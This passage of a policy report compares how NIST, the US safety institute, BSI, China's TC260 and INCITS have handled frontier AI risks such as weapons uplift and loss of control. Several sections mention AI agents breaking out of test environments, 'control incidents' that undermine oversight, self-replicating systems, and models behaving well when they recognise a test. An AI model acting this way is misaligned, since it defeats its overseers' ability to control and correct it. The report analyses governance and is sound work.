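Researchers had offered NIST guidance that went much further. In 2022 Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, largely for the people drafting the framework. The paper recommended that organisations include factors that could lead to a catastrophe in every risk assessment, and look for harmful uses that the designers hadn't intended. Its subtitle included the words "catastrophic risks", language that researchers had avoided in their 2019 submission to NIST.

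Their work may have helped get the sentence about stopping into the framework. NIST could have gone further without a vote, but it chose to write general guidance that would suit a hospital or a bank. So the lack of a ballot wasn't enough to give catastrophic risk a substantial place in the framework.

### Biological weapons in the 2024 profile

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that was much more specific about danger than the 2021 law. The order's definition of a risky general-purpose model included models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order also required NIST to write a companion to its framework that covered generative AI.

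NIST published this companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. It covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. It lists the risks alphabetically, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The others include confabulation (a model's confident false statements), bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

The CBRN entry is fairly reassuring. NIST cited research that found language models gave would-be attackers little help beyond what a search engine offers, and noted that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. It was more concerned about specialised tools for designing molecules and organisms, and recommended continued monitoring. People worried about extreme risks could reasonably find this complacent, because the cited studies had tested models that were already going out of date.

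The suggested actions are more useful than the description. One is to plan, before developing a highly capable model, how to test it for dangerous CBRN or cyber capabilities. Another is to plan for halting development if the risk becomes unacceptable. Both resemble parts of a frontier safety framework, but the profile sets no capability threshold and is voluntary.

Loss of control is almost absent from the profile, although the order had mentioned it. NIST confined the profile to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. In 2024 researchers could already compare how well people planned a biological attack on paper with and without a chatbot, but they had much less evidence about models evading their operators. NIST's standard of evidence can explain why only one of these subjects got a full entry, whereas a political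 mandate can't, because the order raised both.

### Three names for one centre

Two days after Biden signed the order, the government announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Unlike the team behind the framework, its staff would test frontier models. In April 2024, it appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and was well known for his work on loss of control. By August, the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before release.

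The institute also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of frontier models, with advice on predicting dangerous capabilities, protecting a model's weights and deciding whether to release it. The draft took the institute less than nine months and was much closer to a frontier safety framework than anything SC 42 had published.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its agreements with developers and its job of testing for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gained a more competitive role, which was to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden vulnerabilities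 in them and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. A few months later it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has probably not narrowed its work to machines smarter than people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The government now says "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. NIST changed its main web page on AI the day after the order, and the page, which dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre's new name almost certainly comes from the order too.

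| Name | From | What changed in the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Test frontier models and write safety guidance |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | Concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, assess foreign models, oppose foreign regulation |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | No clear change, apart from the new terminology |

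Even so, the centre's subject matter widened that autumn. Together with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, it published voluntary advice on "control incidents" involving AI agents during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines these as incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's restrictions or oversight. Ten years earlier, IEEE's superintelligence committee had wanted a special review whenever a system was not corrigible. NIST had considered dangers of this kind too speculative for its 2024 profile, but by September 2026 there were real incidents to learn from.

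### Measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026, NIST's testing centre released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. The draft follows a related one from January, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

In an earlier announcement about research with the non-profit OpenMined, NIST used "uplift" to mean gains in workers' productivity, but the same methods can also measure dangerous kinds of uplift.

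The most direct method is a randomised trial. Researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other an ordinary search engine, and compare how well each does at a task. Medicine uses the same basic method, but AI creates additional problems, which *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. For instance, a model may change before the study is finished, and volunteers may be better or worse than real attackers at getting answers out of it.

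Sample size is a more ordinary problem. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 10 (20%) succeed with the search engine while 15 (30%) succeed with the model. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points worse with the model to 27 points better. The result is therefore compatible with the model being no help and with it more than doubling the chance of success. The researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%. The IEEE group behind P3395 had criticised OpenAI's biological study for much the same reason. A recognised guideline would make it harder for a company to present a small trial as proof of safety.

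A benchmark is cheaper because it needs no volunteers. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. The questions concern processes that could produce either a useful substance or a harmful one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

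DualChem measures what a model knows and whether it will answer. It is weaker evidence about uplift, since a correct answer doesn't help someone who could have found it anyway or who can't put it into practice. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. A public guideline can explain how to run such tests while the tests themselves stay secret, which addresses one of the main reasons for keeping dangerous-capability testing out of a large committee.

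### A centre without a permanent head

Sixteen days before the uplift draft appeared, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP anonymously that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

At first sight the uplift draft contradicts the report, as do the October advice on control incidents and the DualChem benchmark. The article is more precise further down. What the centre had stopped releasing was its reports on how safely particular AI systems were performing, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre was still publishing advice on *how* to test models. (On 9 November NIST also released a draft on attacks against AI systems, which NIST (2026) announced through its cybersecurity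 programme, so it says little about the centre.)

The missing reports matter more than the continuing guidance in one respect, because a guideline on measuring uplift can improve everyone's tests, but the public can't learn from it which models are dangerous. If the centre finds that a popular model gives substantial help with a chemical weapon and doesn't publish the result, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account. Security may be a good reason to withhold details of such a finding, but it would not justify withholding every evaluation.

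The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted only days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. According to an Executive Gov headline, the departing director is Chris Fall and the acting head is Raman, who also runs NIST. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics of the informal link to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and the centre might then test more models but publish less about them.

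### The accord and a self-regulatory body

On the day Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence", leaders of the largest AI companies met at the White House, and six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary safety accord. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise lists internal controls, audits and board oversight.

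This closely resembles Commitment 8 of the European Code, but the accord has no comparable legal backing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the deal as companies policing themselves, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that they did. The White House was considering turning the commitments into binding rules.

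A few days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. It is supposed to put the accord into practice. As part of this, Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

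The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, oversees the best-known American example of such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. It works partly because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and the commission must approve most of its rules. If the AI version had similar powers and a government agency behind it, it could move faster than SC 42 and still put real pressure on its members. Without those powers and that backing, its members might write tests that they already pass.

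Either way, the new body would compete with the traditional standards bodies over the same subject. Before 2026, frontier developers had little reason to spend years in ISO meetings, and they would have even less if the US government recognised rules they could write themselves.

### Mandate, expertise and evidence

The American case supports the institutional-incentives explanation fairly strongly. Under a general instruction from Congress, NIST wrote one sentence about catastrophic risk. After an executive order named specific dangers, it wrote an entry on CBRN weapons and set up an institute to test for such dangers. The government announced the institute months before it hired Christiano, so the mandate came before most of the expertise, as it did in Europe.

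A federal directive also prompted NIST's later work on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as its motivation. The report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

In-house expertise still mattered. An order can require an agency to write about biological weapons, but specialists have to design the tests and persuade developers to share unreleased models. The 2023 framework shows what a capable agency produced with few such specialists and no specific request. It is harder to say what the specialists would have achieved without the order, because they probably would not have worked for NIST.

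### How long the work can last

The institute's testing continued even though Biden's successor revoked the order that was its original basis less than 15 months after it was issued. Scale's partnership with the institute, announced in February 2025, continued through two changes of name and produced its first benchmark twenty months later. The government also remained interested in biological, chemical and cyber threats, perhaps because both administrations could call them matters of national security.

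The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove some near-term ethical topics from the 2023 framework, namely references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Bias was a safer subject than catastrophic risk in most standards bodies, but in Washington after 2025 the reverse was closer to the truth.

An international standard is harder to get rid of, because a new government can change its country's vote but can't withdraw an ISO document by itself. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project that could move its work into that system. It prepares preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", with help from outside experts and offers them to standards bodies as a starting point. A committee that accepts one can skip some of the slow early drafting, though its members can still rewrite the text and must still vote on it.

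The first zero drafts covered documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. NIST also considered drafts on terminology and on ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images. None of these topics was specifically about catastrophic risk. The testing draft comes closest, because a general standard on how to plan a test, report it and state its uncertainty would also apply to tests for dangerous capabilities.

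The centre's guidance on uplift and control incidents would be a more obvious candidate. Once comments on the uplift draft close in February 2027, NIST could offer a version to a standards committee, perhaps through INCITS, the American organisation whose project 594202x concerns frontier AI risk. That version would then have to pass the votes that NIST has so far been able to avoid.

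## Britain and China: two national bodies compared

Any text that NIST offers to SC 42 needs the votes of national bodies, which are very different organisations. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is an independent company that sells standards and certificates, while the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is part of the government. If state control leads a standards body to work on catastrophic risk, comparing these two should show it.

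The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published AI standards on subjects such as health care and facial recognition. A committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) has published a framework that warns of AI-assisted weapons and of machines seizing power from people. But the framework is not a standard, and the British government had already taken up the same dangers through an institution separate from BSI.

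### BSI's income and independence

BSI dates from 1901, operates under a Royal Charter and has no shareholders. Its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* puts revenue for the year at £748.9 million, from 74,502 clients in 184 countries. BSI funds its work as the national body by selling standards and related training, certification and advice. More than 20,000 clients hold a BSI certificate for one standard, ISO 9001 on quality management.

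Outsiders do most of BSI's drafting. BSI counts 12,643 members on 1,564 committees, and most are volunteers. A subject therefore gets a standard only if people are willing to write it and, usually, customers will pay for it.

A standard on frontier AI would have few customers, since perhaps a couple of dozen companies develop such models and hardly any are British. ISO/IEC 42001 is a much better product because any company that uses AI can buy the text and then pay BSI to audit it. The UK Government and BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) tries to limit this conflict of interest with a rule that decisions about national standards must not favour BSI's commercial businesses.

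BSI does write standards that are unlikely to make much money. It recently published one on suicide awareness in the workplace. In March 2023 it started a programme with the government on standards for investment in nature, and the first of these appeared in 2025.

The memorandum has no legal force, and BSI's position as national body has no basis in statute, as BSI (2024) acknowledged when it announced the agreement. The government promises to respect BSI's independence. It can ask for a standard, but BSI then negotiates its timing and content. The government also contributes money every year for standards work that might not happen if left to the market.

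So ministers who wanted a British standard on frontier AI could have asked BSI for one and helped pay for it, much as they did for nature. There is no public sign that they did this for AI before autumn 2026.

### BS 8611 and the hazards of robots

BSI published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016, eight months before the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. BSI's robotics committee developed the guide, and Alan Winfield, who co-chaired IEEE's committee on general principles, helped to write it.

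The guide takes the risk assessment that engineers use for machinery and applies it to *ethical harm*, meaning anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. It lists 20 hazards, including deception, loss of privacy, addiction to robots and loss of jobs, and suggests ways to reduce each one and check that the measures work.

Under BS 8611, the designers of a companion robot for people with dementia, for example, should consider whether a user might mistake the robot for a living creature or become too attached to it. They could make it look more like a machine and then watch how a few users treat it. An ordinary safety standard would cover only physical hazards, such as the robot knocking somebody over.

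One of the 20 hazards is a self-learning system that exceeds its remit, which is a mild form of loss of control. BSI had robots in mind, so the hazard includes cases as minor as a robot learning to enter a bedroom it should stay out of. The guide also advises against designing robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people. All the provisions are recommendations, and BSI kept the document as a guide in its 2023 revision.

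In 2016 there was very little evidence that robots addicted or deceived people on any scale. BSI's volunteers still wrote about these hazards in BS 8611, because a guide can list a hazard for designers to consider without setting a limit on it. They could have written about dangerous capabilities in the same way, which weakens the view that catastrophic risk was too immature a subject for standards bodies.

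### Later British standards and the AI Standards Hub

Much of the work of BSI's AI committee, ART/1, is following and adopting texts from elsewhere. It is the mirror committee for SC 42 and also for JTC 21, SC 42's European counterpart, because BSI stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU. In May 2026, for example, BSI issued a draft of the European standard on AI cybersecurity, *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026), under ART/1's name. A sample of the AI Standards Hub's catalogue consists mostly of ISO, IEC and European documents with a British prefix.

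The documents BSI wrote itself are about particular uses of AI. BS 30440 (2023) sets out how to validate AI products for health care. BS 9347 (2024) covers the ethical use of facial recognition in video surveillance, and SecurityBrief UK reported that it was meant to build public trust and curb bias. BSI also promoted ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. Quinn's *UK Sets Global Benchmark With New ISO For AI Auditors* credits BSI with creating it, although SC 42 developed it. BSI had a clear interest in that subject as both a national body and a certifier.

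The AI Standards Hub, which began in October 2022, is a government-funded partnership between BSI, the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory. It keeps a database of standards, trains people to use them and helps newcomers to take part. It also does research, which according to AI Standards Hub includes gap analyses and policy recommendations. The Hub doesn't write standards, but it could have told the government that there was no standard on frontier risk.

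The Hub suggests that the government was willing to spend money on AI standards before ChatGPT appeared. It spent that money getting more people to use and shape the existing system, which had almost nothing on catastrophic risk.

### Why the government used another institution

A year after the Hub opened, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days earlier, listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the summit's main concerns. The government encouraged frontier developers to publish their own safety policies. The paper described practices such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights, but made none of them compulsory.

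In November 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of a government department. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, and research the risks.

A committee of BSI volunteers could not have done AISI's job of testing models. AISI can hire full-time specialists and make confidential arrangements with developers, whereas a standards committee needs a wide range of members and a public consultation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models and attracting good technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. This explains why the government did not ask BSI to test models, but not why nobody asked it to write down the parts of the subject that needed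 no secret information, such as who in a company should be able to stop a release.

AISI also cannot force the companies it tests to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed 17 days later. AISI's access therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on the developers.

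British MPs wanted the law to settle some questions of AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, starting with its failure to define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The MPs argue that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

That is a good reason for BSI not to choose a limit by itself. BSI could still standardise the measurements and leave the limit to ministers.

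### AISI's plan for best practice

On 12 October 2026, AISI announced that it would help develop technical practices for frontier AI. The plan is partly a way to carry out the prime minister's promise to the UN General Assembly three weeks earlier that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also gives a technical reason. Rapid gains in capability have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model. The MPs' report mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A standard that applied only when a product went on sale would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

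AISI wants to work with developers and others to establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is not trying to impose requirements. It also plans to draw on other technical authorities, including the US testing centre.

This is close to the division of labour Roberts and Ziosi recommended between faster institutions and traditional standards bodies. AISI had some recent experience of agreeing guidance with others through an international network of ten members, which include the United States, Japan and Kenya but not China. The network completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

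AISI also has a route into formal standards. The OECD lists SC 42 among the bodies through which AISI contributes to international work on AI safety. However, Roberts and Ziosi found in 2025 that relations between SC 42 and the safety institutes were weak, and the OECD listing is little evidence that they have improved.

The plan's main weakness is that AISI would write rules with companies whose goodwill it needs. If it proposed an expensive rule, a developer could refuse to adopt it and become slower to share its next model. The easiest outcome would be a description of what the leading labs already do, which would mainly help weaker developers.

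Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest creating some pressure through firms that evaluate other companies' AI. AISI would help set requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, Britain's accreditation service would certify those firms, and the government would buy from them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, could become the industry standard, since several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. It might become a standard in practice without a vote in BSI. AISI would need a wider mandate to do all this.

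### Who directs TC260

SAC represents China in ISO and IEC and runs hundreds of technical committees at home. Its National Technical Committee 260 on cybersecurity (TC260) has written the most about AI safety. A different SAC committee follows SC 42, so TC260 doesn't decide how China votes there.

TC260 takes direction from SAC and from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and generative AI. The committee's members include universities, research institutes and large companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so officials don't write every clause. But the regulator can tell the committee what standards it needs and then make companies use them.

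Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, and those with GB/T are recommended. The difference can be smaller in practice, because a regulator may expect a company to show that it meets a recommended standard before it can offer a service. Britain has no comparable AI regulator backing BSI's standards.

### Weapons and loss of control in the Chinese framework

TC260 wrote about loss of control well before it published the framework. In January 2021 it issued a practice guide that sorts the ethical risks of AI into five kinds: loss of control, harm to society, infringement of rights, discrimination and unclear responsibility. In the guide, TC260 asks developers to be cautious about autonomous AI that can copy or improve itself, and to keep assessing whether it might get out of control. Like BS 8611, it is guidance and sets no test, but the risks it covers are much closer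 to those that worried IEEE's superintelligence committee.

The AI Safety Governance Framework followed on 9 September 2024. TC260 translated it into English, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reissued the translation as *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework was partly a diplomatic document. Its stated aims include carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promoting consensus among governments, companies and others.

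Most of the risks in it would be familiar to a reader of SC 42's reports: bias, opaque decisions, poor data, leaks of personal information. It also contains two passages on catastrophic risk:

- AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.
- Future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people.

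TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data about weapons out of the training material, a safeguard that an auditor could check fairly easily. The framework is much vaguer about how a developer should detect a system that seeks power.

TC260 revised the framework in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, including "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. "Loss of control" here means that dangerous knowledge spreads to people who should not have it. China Daily explains that training datasets are so broad that they may contain basic knowledge about such weapons.

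Version 2.0 separately addresses loss of control in the more usual sense. It adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an addendum calls for people to keep ultimate control over AI. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary quoted by China Daily that the principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival.

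The new version of the framework expanded its coverage of near-term ethics as well as catastrophic risk. It covers emotional dependence on chatbots and the possibility that students will stop learning to think for themselves. TC260 also reorganised its safety advice around the stages of an AI system's life, with technical recommendations for each, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

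TC260 could name a danger relatively easily because its framework is advisory, and no company loses its licence for ignoring the passage on self-replication. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that an official from China's national computer emergency response centre described the aims of version 2.0 in terms of international cooperation and sharing the benefits of AI. This is the language of government policy, and an auditor would probably find it hard to use.

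### What Chinese standards make companies do

TC260's most important text for AI companies is probably TC260-003, its basic security requirements for generative AI services, published in February 2024. This technical document ranks one step below a national standard, but it supports the CAC's rules on generative AI. Before registering a public chatbot with the authorities, a company has to assess the service against these requirements and submit the results.

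One sentence in its general provisions, published seven months before the framework, deals with catastrophic risk. It says that providers *shall* pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the danger that someone will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence is worded as a requirement, but a company could claim to be paying close attention without running any tests.

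The rest of TC260-003 is much more exact. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses. Companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. They must test the model on at least 300 of them, and it has to refuse at least 95% of those.

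With 300 questions, the model must therefore refuse at least 285 and may answer up to 15. That margin might be tolerable for insults, but it would be far too generous for instructions on growing a lethal pathogen, because one good answer could be enough. The questions have to cover the political and discriminatory risks in the annex, but that list does not name weapons. Its closest entries are the promotion of terrorism and a general item for content that the law prohibits, so a company could include weapons questions but could also pass without many.

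TC260 turned these rules into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, in April 2025, and kept the 31 risks. It published two related standards at about the same time, one on the security of training data and one on the security of data labelling. A mandatory standard, GB 45438, requires companies to label AI-generated content. None of the four standards sets a test for whether a model can help with weapons or escape its operators' control.

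| | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Early ethics guide | BS 8611 (2016) includes a system exceeding its remit among 20 hazards | Practice guide (2021) makes loss of control one of five kinds of risk |
| Government-led paper on frontier risk | UK Government paper (2023) covers misuse and loss of control | TC260's framework (2024, revised 2025) covers both |
| Checkable rules for AI products | BS 30440 (2023) covers health care | TC260-003 (2024) and GB/T 45654 (2025) mostly cover content |
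| Test for weapons knowledge or loss of control | None in these standards | None in these standards |

When version 1.0 of the framework came out, SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow its basic elements over the coming months. The 2025 standards are a poor test of that prediction, and weak evidence against the framework's influence, because their main subjects were already fixed. TC260 had released the draft of GB/T 45654 in May 2024, before the framework existed.

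### Does state direction explain the difference?

State direction explains some of the difference between the two bodies. TC260 could publish a framework on weapons and runaway AI without showing that anyone would buy it, and the CAC could make companies use a detailed test within months. BSI can't make companies use a test, and its income comes largely from standards and certificates that thousands of ordinary companies want.

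Although the state directed TC260's work, the detailed part of the Chinese standards mostly left out catastrophic risk. The regulator's most urgent concern was chatbots' public output, especially about politics, so the question banks and pass rates focused on that. State direction got TC260 to work hard on the state's priorities, and catastrophic risk was still a minor one in 2024, when it received one sentence.

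The British government was also concerned about these dangers, and published its paper on them almost eleven months before TC260's framework. It gave the work to a new institute that could test models, whereas China used a committee inside its standards system. Comparing the Chinese framework with BSI's catalogue therefore exaggerates the gap, because the framework is a policy document and the catalogue is a list of standards. It is fairer to compare the framework with the British government's paper, which names quite similar dangers and requires similarly little.

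China also shows that having frontier developers on a standards committee is not enough to produce tests for dangerous capabilities. American frontier developers have mostly stayed away from these committees, but Alibaba, which builds large models, takes part in TC260, and the 2025 standards still have no such tests. Companies may, however, send staff who know about content moderation and compliance rather than people who study deception or biological misuse.

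An explanation based on incentives fits both cases better. BSI had no customer for a standard on frontier risk and, as far as is publicly known, no government request for one. TC260 had a powerful customer, the CAC, which had an immediate use for rules about content.

Regulators were not alone in preferring to deal with present harms first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risk. Its reason is that those harms are already happening, while the potential triggers of a catastrophe are poorly understood. Contributors include Chris Brown of BSI and staff from Alibaba, Huawei and SaferAI, though the report doesn't represent their organisations' positions.

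The same researchers want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. TC260's refusal tests already provide a format for this, with a minimum number of questions and a pass mark. TC260 could add weapons as a named category and require a much higher refusal rate. A test for loss of control would take longer to develop, because a system that deceives its operators may also behave well when it recognises a test.

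## New formal projects on frontier AI risk in INCITS and ISO/IEC

By the end of 2025, neither BSI nor TC260 had written a standard for testing and controlling the most dangerous AI models. In 2026 an American committee started one, and SC 42 took up two pieces of work that could support or compete with it.

The American project is INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is one of the organisations that ANSI accredits to write American standards. The project had been approved by 29 May, when ANSI published *Registration Is Open* (2026). On 16 June, ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part in the project (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

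### Scope and stage

ANSI describes the project's subject as the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, whose growing capabilities may endanger public safety and security. It gives two examples, advanced cybersecurity threats and biological threats. The project therefore focuses entirely on severe risk, which was one of eight objectives in the outline of SC 42's guidance on generative AI.

ANSI's examples do not include loss of control. But the list is not complete, and Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, did mention "increasingly autonomous" systems, so the drafters could still cover loss of control. By contrast, the scope of IEEE's P3395 names rogue AI, but the project's leaders decided to leave the subject out.

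In a June press release, ANSI (2026) called 594202x a "newly approved framework", which is easy to misread because only the project had been approved. By early December there was no public sign of a draft or a ballot. The latest public news of the project was that a panel discussed it at ANSI's summit in Denver at the end of July.

The agenda for that day, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as "drawing on the risk management processes published by leading developers". So the drafters are starting from frontier safety frameworks, and want to turn a few companies' separate promises into one text that any developer could follow.

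In *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), ANSI reported that speakers had examined how capability thresholds and threat modelling could stand in for data that does not yet exist. Threat modelling breaks an attack into steps to identify where AI would help most. To shut down a hospital's computers, for instance, an attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get in unnoticed and spread through the network. If most attackers fail at finding the flaw, developers should test how well their models find flaws and base the threshold on that skill. This doesn't require a record of past AI-assisted attacks, but developers will measure the wrong skill if they misjudge which step is hardest.

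The speakers also discussed how to word a standard so that it lasts. A standard that named a particular benchmark could be out of date before publication, while one that only required "adequate testing" would let almost anything pass. They considered how to certify models that keep changing, a problem that had worried Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees.

### The Frontier Model Forum's part

ANSI has not said publicly who proposed 594202x. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, is the most likely proposer, or at least an early supporter. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and chaired the panel in Denver.

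The Forum had already argued for separate treatment of frontier risks in its September 2025 comments to NIST, *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) It said that advanced models may have capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could lead to rapid, large-scale and irreversible harm, and that the "unique nature of those risks" had led to a new instrument, the frontier safety framework. Eight months later, INCITS had a project on "unique risks", and ANSI used the same two fields as examples. The overlap suggests, but does not prove, that the Forum wrote the proposal.

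NIST probably did not lead the work on 594202x. At the summit, Craig Schlenoff, who runs NIST's AI standards division, listed the standards efforts his laboratory leads. His slides, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026), include the zero drafts on testing and documentation but not 594202x. However, Jesse Dunietz, a NIST computer scientist, sat on the panel about 594202x.

The Forum can offer the drafters a good deal of material. Its Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream has published papers on thresholds, capability tests and the components of a safety framework, and aims to create standard evaluation protocols and reporting requirements. The workstream relies heavily on staff from member companies, along with outside experts.

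INCITS will also have to decide which models count as frontier AI. In *Our mission*, the Forum defines a frontier model, for its own membership, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition keeps up with the technology, unlike the EU's fixed threshold for training computation. But it would be risky in a safety standard, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after newer models overtake it.

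Frontier developers had mostly stayed away from standards committees before this. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists more than forty participating organisations as of about April 2024, including IBM, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NIST, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. An Anthropic lawyer chaired a different panel in Denver, on AI agents, which shows some interest in standards but doesn't establish that Anthropic is helping to write this standard.

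The same list includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports work on threats to human survival. So at least one organisation concerned with such threats had joined the American committee about two years before 594202x began, but its membership was not enough to produce such a project sooner. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, which had asked NIST for safety standards in 2019, also had a research fellow, Deepika Raman, on the Denver panel.

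### From an American standard to an international one

INCITS's AI committee writes American standards and is also the US mirror committee for SC 42. The people who draft 594202x, or their colleagues, can therefore decide the US position on an international version, and ANSI would present that position in ISO.

One of the two main ways they could do this is for the United States to propose a new SC 42 project, with the American text as its outline. If all 49 participating countries voted yes or no, the proposal would need 33 votes in favour and five supporting countries willing to name experts. A working group could then rewrite any or all of the text.

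Alternatively, ISO and IEC have a fast-track procedure that lets a participating country submit a finished standard straight to the enquiry ballot. This avoids years of drafting, but approval is harder to win. If only the same 49 countries voted, 13 votes against would block the text. Countries that didn't help write it might also resent being asked to approve American rules with few changes, and some could object that SC 42 already has a Chinese-led project on the risks of generative AI.

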